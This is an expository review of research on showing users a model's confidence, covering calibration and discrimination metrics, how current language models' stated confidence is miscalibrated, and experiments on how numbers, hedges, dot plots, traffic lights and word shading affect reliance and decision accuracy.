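# Showing users a model's confidence: effects on felt responsibility, decision quality and learning from feedback

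## What a model's confidence means and what is measured when people see it

Many systems that help people make decisions show how uncertain each prediction is. A diagnostic program may put "90%" beside a diagnosis, a sales forecast may come as a range, and a chatbot may begin an answer with "probably". A *confidence score* is the probability a model assigns to a prediction being correct. An *uncertainty display* is anything that shows a user how uncertain a prediction is, whether in numbers, words, intervals, colours or plots. Designers add these displays so that users can judge when to rely on a prediction. Researchers want to know whether people then make better decisions, feel more responsible for them and improve with experience. A display could have any one of these effects without the others.

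A doctor deciding which patients to send for a breast biopsy might use a model that predicts whether each patient has cancer and gives a confidence score, but the doctor makes the final decision. In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) used a similar case to argue that the doctor should see the score. Work on model transparency had concentrated on explaining why a model made a particular prediction, but an explanation may not show whether the model had enough information to make it. The score could help the doctor decide which predictions to rely on and which to check. Developers could also use it to find groups for which the model has little data, such as younger patients, who are rare in breast-cancer records.

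This argument comes from a literature review, and it depends on the score being accurate and the doctor understanding it. Bhatt and colleagues themselves describe how the second condition could fail. If the model showed a 95% interval around each predicted cancer stage, the intervals might be so wide that many healthy patients seemed to have possible early cancer, and doctors might start overriding the model every time. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) combined interviews with a survey of 1,000 people and found that people understood "AI confidence" in diverse and ambiguous ways, so designers cannot assume that everyone interprets the number the same way.

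### Where the score comes from

A classifier, which sorts cases into categories, usually computes a probability for each category, and the largest is the confidence score. A forecasting model predicts a quantity, so its uncertainty is expressed as an interval. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a city's predicted crimes, 943 ± 10. A 95% interval should contain the true number 95 times in 100.

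Language models offer several candidates, which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compare:

- The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each with a probability, and these can be combined into a probability for the whole answer. Commercial providers often hide them.
- Software can put the same question to the model many times and count how often the answers agree. This works fairly well but multiplies the computing cost.
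- A prompt can ask the model to output a number from 0 to 100 with its answer.
- The wording of the answer may itself contain hedges such as "might" or "I am not entirely sure".

A person using a chatbot normally sees only the last two, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The four do not all carry the same information. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, elicited confidence from five small open models in three formats: a number, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers lost points. No two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25, where 1 would mean that they ordered the questions identically. About 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on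 more than a quarter of those same questions. The confidence a model expresses can therefore depend a good deal on how it is elicited, though larger models may be more consistent.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency, so that predictions given 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the predictions:

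ECE = Σ (predictions in group ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose the doctor's model has made 100 predictions. It gave 50 of them a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those (80%) were right. It gave the other 50 a confidence of 60%, and 30 of those (60%) were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, each group holds half the predictions, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The model is slightly *overconfident* because its confidence is, on average, higher than its accuracy.

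A score with a low ECE may not be useful. The same model was right 70 times in 100 overall. If it had given every prediction a confidence of 70%, its ECE would have been zero, but the scores would not have helped the doctor decide which patients to look at twice. A constant score lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The original scores have an AUROC of 0.62 and the constant score has 0.5, although the constant score has the better ECE.

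A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose the model had given 95% to all 70 correct predictions and 85% to all 30 wrong ones. Discrimination would be perfect, but the ECE would be 0.29. A doctor who took the numbers at face value would put far too much trust in the wrong predictions, but one who had noticed that 85% always meant an error could decide every case correctly.

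On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, the models' stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers, so stated confidence looked better. But it mostly stayed close to the models' average accuracy, and agreement was about twice as good at separating questions the models got right from those they got wrong. Agreement also had the better Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, which reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

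### How well current language models are calibrated

Developers rarely publish figures on how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy, known as calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration figures. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, who generally find that models are overconfident.

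*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, in a preregistered study. The models were overconfident on average, with 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but the direction of the error depended on difficulty. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, and they were right about 10% of the time. On easy reading and science questions, most of them were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, and it would arise if difficulty affected accuracy more than confidence. A user therefore cannot correct the scores by subtracting ten points from each one, because that would make the scores on easy questions worse.

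Calibration differs widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and found ECEs from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an ECE of 0.086, but the gap between it and GPT-5 is about as large as the variation between runs. Calibration errors are larger on harder material. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models it studied were overconfident on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, by 10 percentage points for the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, and by as much as 60 for the worst.

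On open research problems, a model's stated confidence can be far too high and still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then attempt them. Its average stated chance across the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%), which gives an ECE of 0.51. Selecting problems by their high scores probably inflated the gap, because a problem could enter the list through an overestimate. The scores still ranked solved problems above unsolved ones more often than chance would, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it scored at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Someone could have used the ranking to choose which problems to work on, but would have been far off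 if they had read "75%" as three chances in four.

A model's confidence can also discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about financial documents. When the model had only the relevant files, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, and about 83% were right. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy may be smaller, but grading errors don't change how little the confidence varied between answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that on the narrow task of guessing a writer's age, five of six leading models had confidence that was either unrelated to correctness or higher on the wrong answers.

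### Doubt about the case and doubt about the model

Two patients may both receive a score of 60% for different reasons. One has test results that cancer produces about as often as a harmless condition does. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the case itself. Training the model on more patients with the same tests would not remove it, although a more reliable test might. The other patient is 28, and the training data contained very few women of that age. The uncertainty in her score is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from too little training data on similar cases, and more data on young patients would reduce it.

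For the patient with ambiguous results, the doctor might sensibly order another test, since she would be reading the same ambiguous evidence as the model. With the 28-year-old, she may have reason to prefer her own judgement if she has seen many young patients. Neither a single percentage nor the ECE distinguishes the two situations.

An ordinary classifier's probabilities mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, according to Bhatt and colleagues, and few methods capture epistemic uncertainty. One method that does is an *ensemble*, in which developers train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the data did not determine the answer. For the 28-year-old, a single model could output 95% even though the models in an ensemble would disagree. Running several models takes more computation, which is one reason many systems don't use ensembles.

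### What the studies measure

Experiments on uncertainty displays measure several things about the user, and treating one as a substitute for another causes much confusion. *Accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. *Reliance* is a behavioural measure of how closely the user's decisions follow the model's predictions. *Over-reliance* means following wrong predictions, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct ones. *Complementarity* means that the person and the model together make better decisions than either does alone.

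Other measures come from questionnaires. A *trust rating* records the user's attitude towards the system, typically through their agreement with statements about how dependable it is. *Self-confidence* is the user's estimate of how likely their judgement is to be correct, and researchers can check its calibration as they check a model's.

Trust can rise while decisions get worse. In an invented example, the doctor sees 100 patients and would decide 65 correctly by herself. The model is right about 70 and wrong about 30. There are only two options, so she is correct whenever she rejects a wrong prediction.

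| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Predictions followed | 74 | 89 |
| Wrong predictions followed (over-reliance) | 16 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Correct predictions rejected (under-reliance) | 12 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 69 |

When she sees the score, she trusts the model more, follows it more often and rejects fewer of its correct predictions. But she also accepts nine more of its mistakes, and her accuracy drops from just above the model's to just below it, so complementarity disappears. Researchers who reported only the first two rows would call the display a success. To improve her accuracy, the score has to change which predictions she follows, not just how many.

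*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, similarly argues that people may trust a system that happens to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Over-reliance is also hard to measure, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong prediction may have followed the model or made the same mistake independently. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide once before seeing the prediction and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often users who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often users who started out right kept their answer despite bad advice.

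Responsibility needs its own measures. If the doctor accepts a "no cancer" prediction with a score of 90% and the patient turns out to have a tumour, *felt responsibility* is how far she says that the decision and its result are hers. *Attributed responsibility* is how far other people hold her, the developer or the hospital responsible. The two can differ, as when a doctor feels that the model made the decision but the patient's family blames her entirely. *Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone else, so it can affect her before anything goes wrong. *Sense of agency* is the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects. A doctor who has clicked "accept" two hundred times in a day may agree that every decision was formally hers but have little sense of having made them.

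### Feedback to the user and feedback to the model

*Outcome feedback* means telling the user the correct answer after the decision. For the doctor, it is the biopsy result. Over many patients, she could learn from it how often a 90% prediction is correct, although she gets no prompt result for the patients she did not refer. Outcome feedback may also override the effect of showing confidence. In an experiment with 5,151 participants, Augenstein found that indicators of confidence and sources changed people's first impressions of a chatbot's answer, but that the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

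*Feedback to the model* means that developers use users' corrections or labels to change the model. The doctor may learn nothing from this. If she wrongly overrides a prediction and the system stores her decision as the right answer, her mistake enters the training data. A hospital can arrange either kind of feedback without the other. If it arranges both, an updated model may assign 90% confidence to a different mix of cases, and what the doctor had learned about that number may no longer hold.

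## How the form of the display changes what people take from it

Suppose a transit app predicts a bus in 10 minutes and estimates how likely it is to come earlier or later. The app could show this uncertainty as a percentage, a phrase, a range of times or a picture. All of these would come from the same estimate, but a rider would have to use each one differently to decide when to leave. In some experiments that compare formats, the format changed people's decisions, and in others it made no measurable difference. The results differ partly because people had to make different kinds of decisions.

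### What the reader has to do

A bus rider needs to know how early to be at the stop, which depends on the chance that the bus has already gone and on how bad it would be to miss it. Kay (2016), in *Designing for User-facing Uncertainty in Everyday Sensing and Prediction*, pointed out that the rider probably does not need to know when the bus is most likely to come, because anyone who reaches the stop at exactly that time will often have missed it.

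A percentage gives the chance of one event. "There is a 90% chance that the bus will come in 7 minutes or later" is enough for a rider who can accept missing one bus in ten. Someone on the way to a job interview might want to be 98% sure of catching the bus, and can't work out from that sentence when to get to the stop. The reader also has to know which event the percentage refers to, and a bare "AI confidence: 90%" doesn't make that clear.

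Readers have to turn a verbal hedge, such as "the bus will probably be here in 10 minutes", into a rough probability. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reviews research finding that different people interpret the same phrase differently and that context also changes the interpretation. A language model's wording may also be a poor guide to its uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models use such phrases, cites earlier findings that models hedge little because they favour helpful, decisive answers. Readers therefore can't take the absence of "probably" as a sign that the model's uncertainty is low.

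Intervals such as "6 to 16 minutes" are easy to misread, and Leffrang and Müller describe several common mistakes in *Should I Follow this Model?*. People shown an interval around a temperature forecast often take its ends for the day's high and low. Others treat the ends as sharp boundaries, or assume that every value between them is equally likely.

Kay developed the *quantile dot plot* to avoid some of these problems. It divides the predicted distribution into equally likely outcomes and draws each one as a dot above its time. With 50 dots, each stands for a 2% chance. A rider who sees three dots to the left of the 7-minute mark can work out that someone arriving in 7 minutes has a 3 × 2% = 6% chance of missing the bus. Kay found that these plots made people's probability estimates about 15% more precise, and attributed the gain partly to people's ability to take in a small number of objects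 at a glance.

Designers can also vary the size or colour of a mark, for example by drawing a thicker arrow for a more likely route. The reader can see at once which route is more likely but can't work out the probability. Software can highlight the doubtful parts of a long answer from a language model. The reader then has to find the uncertainty, evaluate it and decide how to respond, which *U-Lens* (2026) treats as a process that continues while the person reads the answer.

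### Decisions that depend on the whole distribution

Fernandes and colleagues tested ten displays of predicted bus arrival times. Participants chose when to catch a bus, a program drew the actual arrival time at random from the predicted distribution, and participants then saw the result. They could earn more money by spending less time at the stop. Because the researchers knew all the probabilities and payoffs, they could compare each choice with the best one available.

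People using 50-dot plots made choices with an expected payoff of 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than with a point prediction alone (95% interval: 2 to 8). Each person's choices were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 fewer than without any uncertainty display. People did nearly as well with cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus will have come by each moment. They did better with these than with intervals or density curves, although earlier researchers had suspected that the public would find cumulative curves hard to read. A rider can read the chance of having missed the bus directly from a cumulative curve, but has to judge an area to get it from a density curve.

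Sentences stating a probability did worse than dot plots and cumulative curves, and how well they worked depended on which probability they stated. That makes sense if a single probability is useful for some decisions but not others.

People also improved with practice. Over the experiment, the average quality of decisions made with the best displays rose by about 5 percentage points, and their standard deviation fell by about 4. Some of this may have come from learning how the game paid out, since participants saw the result of every choice. Still, results from an experiment with only one or two decisions per person could understate how useful a display is once people are used to it.

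A larger experiment found no advantage for richer displays. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) first found that people did better with some display of uncertainty than with a prediction alone. In their second experiment, 600 people each made 40 two-way judgements about individuals, such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw an AI prediction and its uncertainty, which was given as a single probability or a spread of probabilities and shown on a needle display or a dot plot. To produce the spread, the researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded how the model's probability varied.

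The spread didn't help more than the single probability (F = 0.28, p = 0.60), and dots didn't show the spread better than a needle, which marked only a uniform range (F = 0.16, p = 0.69). The researchers had predicted both differences. An F value below 1 means that the groups differed no more than chance would produce. The formats also didn't affect how long people took or how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

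The different tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. If a model gives a student a 70% chance of passing, "pass" is the better bet whether the spread runs from 65% to 75% or from 55% to 85%. The spread could help only by showing participants when to prefer their own judgement, and they had no information that the model lacked. Only 34 of the 600 were more accurate than the predictions they received: 11 of the 150 who saw a spread on a needle, and seven or eight in each other group. For the bus rider, the right choice depends on the shape of the distribution, so a format that makes the shape easy to read can help more.

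### Whether people follow the right predictions

A display can also affect which predictions people accept. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 50 online workers to forecast how graduate-school applicants would rank by chance of admission, then repeated the experiment with 27 new people and different applicants. Participants could adopt the model's forecast or enter their own. They saw each applicant with the forecast alone, with a violin plot (a shape that is wider where values are more likely) and with a row of question marks, in which more gold marks meant more uncertainty. The researchers chose applicants so that the model's uncertainty was fairly low for half of them and higher for the rest.

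This table gives the share of trials in which participants adopted the model's forecast:

| | Forecast only | Violin plot | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, first group | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Low uncertainty, second group | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| High uncertainty, first group | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| High uncertainty, second group | 38% | 44% | 30% |

A useful display would raise the figures in the top two rows and lower those in the bottom two. The question marks did this in both groups, but the only change that was statistically reliable in both was the increase for low-uncertainty applicants, with the two displays combined. The violin plot raised adoption of uncertain forecasts in the second group. Yet participants rated the model as more reliable and dependable when they saw the violin plot, so a researcher who collected only trust ratings would have picked the display that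 did less to guide reliance.

Neither display reduced the average error of people's forecasts. The reasons participants gave suggest that the effect was limited because people mostly compared the forecast with their own impression of the applicant, and no format could do much to change that. About half of the reasons for adopting a forecast were that it seemed reasonable or that the person agreed with it, and only 12% were that its uncertainty was low. Of the reasons for rejecting one, 63% were that it seemed wrong or unrealistic, and 13% were that its uncertainty was high.

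Leffrang and Müller found that a vivid display can reduce reliance on a model overall. They asked 79 students to predict how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. The students then saw a model's forecast and could revise their own. The forecast came as a single line, a line with a shaded 95% band, or an *ensemble*, here 20 possible future lines drawn together. The researchers expected both uncertainty displays to make students follow the model more, and the ensemble to have the larger effect.

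The band made no detectable difference. With the ensemble, students changed their answers less than half as much as with the single line, and their final answers were about 45% further from the model's. The researchers measured both effects on a logarithmic scale and entered a very small number wherever a student had changed nothing, so the first figure, unlike the second, depends partly on how many students ignored the forecast completely.

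Following the model less was probably a mistake in the typical case, since the model's median error was 10.9 and the students' was 17.7 before they saw its forecast. However, the average errors were about equal, because the model made a few very large ones. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Leffrang and Müller did not compare forecasts the model was sure of with those it was unsure of, so their result doesn't show whether the students were sensibly cautious or had lost faith in the model in general.

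### Attention, colours and skill with numbers

The format of a display matters partly because it affects whether people look at the uncertainty at all. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Attention, Arousal and Auditor Judgment*, Sanderson, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) tracked people's eyes and pupils as they read AI recommendations. The chart either included the uncertainty or had a line of text beside it giving the margin of error, as is current practice. When the uncertainty was in the chart, people spent longer on it, looked more at its upper and lower bounds, and more often made decisions consistent with it. In a second experiment, experienced auditors at the Big Four accounting firms were more likely to use the uncertainty appropriately when the chart showed it. A margin of error in a caption may therefore satisfy a disclosure rule without influencing anyone's judgement.

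Simple visual cues are easy to notice, but there is less good evidence about which ones work. In *Trusting AI* (2025), 147 people chose moves in three computer games, first with a plain prediction and then with its uncertainty added. When colour saturation showed the uncertainty, 56% of them changed their decisions, compared with 24% for size and 11% for transparency. But each cue appeared in only one game (saturation in a football game, size in Pac-Man and transparency in Minesweeper), so the games could account for the whole difference. Some people may also have changed their minds because they got a second look. The study did not measure whether the new moves were better.

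*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with colours on the same task. The 104 participants answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. One group saw a score for each reply, such as 0.50, and the other saw a green, yellow or red light. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

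Numbers and traffic lights each led to more correct answers on one of these two emails. For the first, the top two replies had scores of 0.50 and 0.24, shown as a yellow light and a red one. The reply with the red light was correct, and 84% of the people who saw lights chose it, compared with 96% of those who saw numbers. For the second, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, so both replies had yellow lights, and 88% of the lights group answered correctly, compared with 66% of the numbers group. With two yellow lights, people had to read both replies and choose, whereas 0.57 and 0.43 looked like a ranking. Traffic lights hide small differences and exaggerate those that cross a threshold, so their usefulness depends on where the designer sets the thresholds. Two emails are too few to show which format is better in general. The numbers group also did better on an email for which the AI was right,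 and the researchers could not explain why.

A reader's skill with numbers probably matters too, but many of these participants were better prepared than the public. Leffrang and Müller's students had taken statistics courses. Zhao and colleagues required people to pass a quiz that tested, among other things, whether they could tell high uncertainty from low in each display. Of the 148 people who finished the quiz, 56 failed. The results therefore apply to people who could already read the displays. The format may matter more for people who cannot, because a format that needs no arithmetic would help them most.

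### Confidence in the tone of an answer

Chatbots often convey confidence through tone alone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested the effect of tone in a preregistered experiment with 304 people. Participants rated factual claims and matters of opinion from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI answer. The same content could appear with hedges such as "I'm not sure", in a neutral tone, or with phrases such as "undoubtedly". Each answer contained either one fact or several facts with statistics and sources.

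On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged answer, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a very confident one. Compared with hedged answers, neutral ones also made people more likely to change sides, but very confident ones did not. People moved away from the AI's position in about 23% of cases after a hedged answer and in about 17.5% after a neutral or very confident one. They didn't seem to misunderstand the hedged answers, because they misjudged which side the AI was on about equally often whatever its tone. More detailed answers had more influence.

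The experiment measured persuasion and can't show whether tone helps people spot errors, because the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct. The researchers also assigned the tone regardless of how sure the model was. On these questions, hedging therefore made people less likely to accept correct answers. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) that did include wrong answers, in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that impersonal phrases in the same experiment, such as "there is an uncertainty, but...", were less effective.

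### Highlighting doubtful parts of an answer

Villavicencio and colleagues studied where in an answer the uncertainty should appear. A chatbot's reply to a medical question may contain several claims, some much more likely to be correct than others, and a single confidence score doesn't show which ones are weaker. More detailed displays would presumably help people find them.

The researchers recruited 275 people and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. That left 192, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs, with 48 in each of four conditions. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o mini had generated in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google in a panel beside it. The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but the uncertainty display differed:

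- One group saw no uncertainty.
- Another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- A third saw a diagram of the main claim with the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The researchers call this *relation-level* uncertainty.
- The last group saw *token-level* uncertainty, with individual words shaded in red. A word's uncertainty was 1 minus the probability the model had given it, so a word with a probability of 0.8 had an uncertainty of 0.2.

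| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, the only reliable change in agreement. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people trusted the AI more without getting better at detecting its errors. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically reliable.

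This may be because the shading measures how predictable each word was, which is often a matter of phrasing. A model may split probability between "doctor" and "physician" without being uncertain about the fact, and it may produce a false statement out of very predictable words. Much of a fluent answer would then stay pale, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this reassured readers. Some participants used the display to find claims to check, while others found it distracting and called it "visual noise".

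The argument diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it did less checking of their own. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. They also opened fewer links, though the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a form of checking in itself. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool had already summarised the key information. Both the single score and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

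People who saw the diagram searched less, but most of the searches they skipped may have been on answers that didn't need checking. They searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong, about the same as the overall rate without a display, and on 16% when it was right. How much of the effect came from the uncertainty scores is unclear. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the claim, which the other groups did not see in that form, and this might have reduced searching even without any scores.

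On these questions, the drop in checking did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because checking often failed. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and being very confident, but got only half of them right. On questions that a quick search would settle, skipping the search because of the display could reduce accuracy much more.

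## When showing confidence improves decisions

A user may read the confidence display correctly, follow the model when its confidence is high, ignore it when its confidence is low, and still decide no better than before. The result depends on how good the user's own judgement is when the model's confidence is low.

Suppose two doctors, Dr Ames and Dr Brook, diagnose the same 100 patients with help from the same model. The model has high confidence in 60 cases and low confidence in 40. Each doctor would get 70 cases right without the model, but they would make their mistakes on different patients.

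| Correct diagnoses | High-confidence cases (60) | Low-confidence cases (40) | All cases (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 57 | 23 | 80 |
| Dr Ames alone | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Dr Brook alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Dr Ames, following only high-confidence predictions | 57 | 28 | 85 |
| Dr Brook, following only high-confidence predictions | 57 | 22 | 79 |

Dr Ames is right 70% of the time, however confident the model is. If she accepts the high-confidence predictions and uses her own judgement for the other patients, she gets 85 right, which is better than she or the model would do alone. Dr Brook is right 80% of the time on the high-confidence cases and 55% on the low-confidence ones. If he follows the same rule, he gets 79 right, one fewer than if he accepted every prediction.

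The gain over the model alone is the number of low-confidence cases multiplied by the difference between the doctor's accuracy and the model's accuracy on those cases:

- Dr Ames: 40 × (0.70 − 0.575) = 5
- Dr Brook: 40 × (0.55 − 0.575) = −1

Both doctors see the same confidence score, which separates the model's right predictions from its wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.78). Dr Brook can't benefit from it because the same patients are difficult for him and for the model. Better calibration would not change that. He would need something the model lacks, such as a physical examination or more experience with that kind of patient.

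The score could still help Dr Brook if he had been using the model badly. Suppose that without scores he accepts its prediction for half of the patients, chosen roughly at random, and uses his own diagnosis for the rest. He would get about 75 right, so the scores would raise his accuracy by four points, even though he would do better by never overruling the model. An experiment can therefore find both that showing confidence helped people and that they did worse than the model alone.

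### The first experiments

Dr Brook's problem seems to explain one of the results that started the debate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration...*, showed people a confidence score with each recommendation. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, attribute this to a lack of complementarity, meaning that the participants also struggled with the cases where the model had low confidence.

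In the first of two experiments by Marusich and colleagues, people who saw an AI's prediction with its probability made more accurate decisions than those who saw only the prediction. The 445 participants made two-way judgements, such as whether someone was a good credit risk, and learned after each one whether it was right. A third group had no AI help. The difference between the two groups with AI help was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and having a prediction at all made a much larger difference. All three groups took about the same time, so the gain from seeing the probability did not come from working more slowly.

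Seven of the 148 people who saw the probability were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only the prediction. These numbers are too small to show that the probability caused the difference. Since participants had no facts that the model lacked, they may have gained as Dr Brook did, by accepting more of the predictions they should have accepted.

It is also unclear how informative the probabilities were. The researchers checked them against the true answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. They reported that scores below about 0.25 marked the predictions that the model got right. With two options, this is almost true by definition, because a probability on the correct side of 50% is less than 0.5 away from the outcome, and its square is therefore below 0.25. The check provides little evidence about whether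 the model's confidence was lower when it was wrong.

Other early work measured agreement with the model instead of accuracy. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants could revise their estimates after seeing the model's. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw a curve showing how likely different rents were. The researchers drew these curves by hand to get the shapes they wanted to study, which were narrow, wide, lopsided or two-humped.

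People who saw a narrow curve ended up closest to the model's estimate, but those who saw a wide or two-humped curve were still at least as close to it as people who saw no curve. On the two-humped curve, the model's marked estimate fell in the dip between the humps, at a rent the curve showed to be very unlikely. McGrath and colleagues concluded that uncertainty displays can persuade people to agree with a model whatever the display shows. The evidence for this is weak, since the differences between the groups fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The experiment also could not show whether people were right to agree with the model, because the researchers used its estimate as the "true" rent when they paid bonuses for accuracy.

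*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately 201 people identified 19 plants and 13 animals from images, with six possible names for each. Participants first chose a name by themselves, then saw the AI's ranking of the names and chose again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each name, as a number and a coloured bar.

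| Correct answers | Before AI help | Ranked names only | Ranked names with probabilities | AI's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 27% | 46% | 53% | 58% |
| Animals | 48% | 59% | 63% | 62% |
| All images | 36% | 52% | 57% | 59% |

Showing probabilities raised overall accuracy by five percentage points, a statistically reliable gain. When plants and animals were analyzed separately, the seven-point gain for plants was reliable and the four-point gain for animals was not, but the two gains are closer than that contrast implies. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues think that people relied on the AI more for plants because they knew less about them. If so, the gain would come mostly from people making fuller use of the model. This fits with the finding that people still did slightly worse overall than if they had always picked the AI's first choice.

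### Alignment with the user's own confidence

The table for the two doctors groups all 40 low-confidence cases together, but a doctor is usually more certain about some patients than others. Suppose Dr Brook is sure about 10 of the 40 and is right about 9 of them, whereas the model is right about 6. For the other 30, he is right about 13 and the model about 17. If he overrules the model only on the 10 patients he is sure about, he gets 57 + 9 + 17 = 83 cases right. He can beat the model after all if he considers both its confidence and his own.

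Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, build on their earlier theoretical work about when a person can successfully combine a model's confidence with their own. They consider a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has cancer, where the model has confidence *A* that the answer is yes and the user has confidence *H*. The theory assumes that a rational user leans further towards yes as these confidences rise, so a user who would order a biopsy at one pair of values would also order one whenever both values were at least as high.

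For this way of deciding to work well, cancer must be at least as common whenever both kinds of confidence are at least as high. The researchers call this *alignment*, and they measure departures from it with the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(yes | *A* = *a*, *H* = *h*) − P(yes | *A* = *a′*, *H* = *h′*)], over all pairs with *a* ≤ *a′* and *h* ≤ *h′*

The error is computed over every pair of situations in which the model and the user are both at least as confident of a yes in the second as in the first. It is the largest drop from the first to the second in how often the answer is yes, or zero if there is no drop. According to the theory, the gap between the best possible decisions and the best that a rational user can make is proportional to this error.

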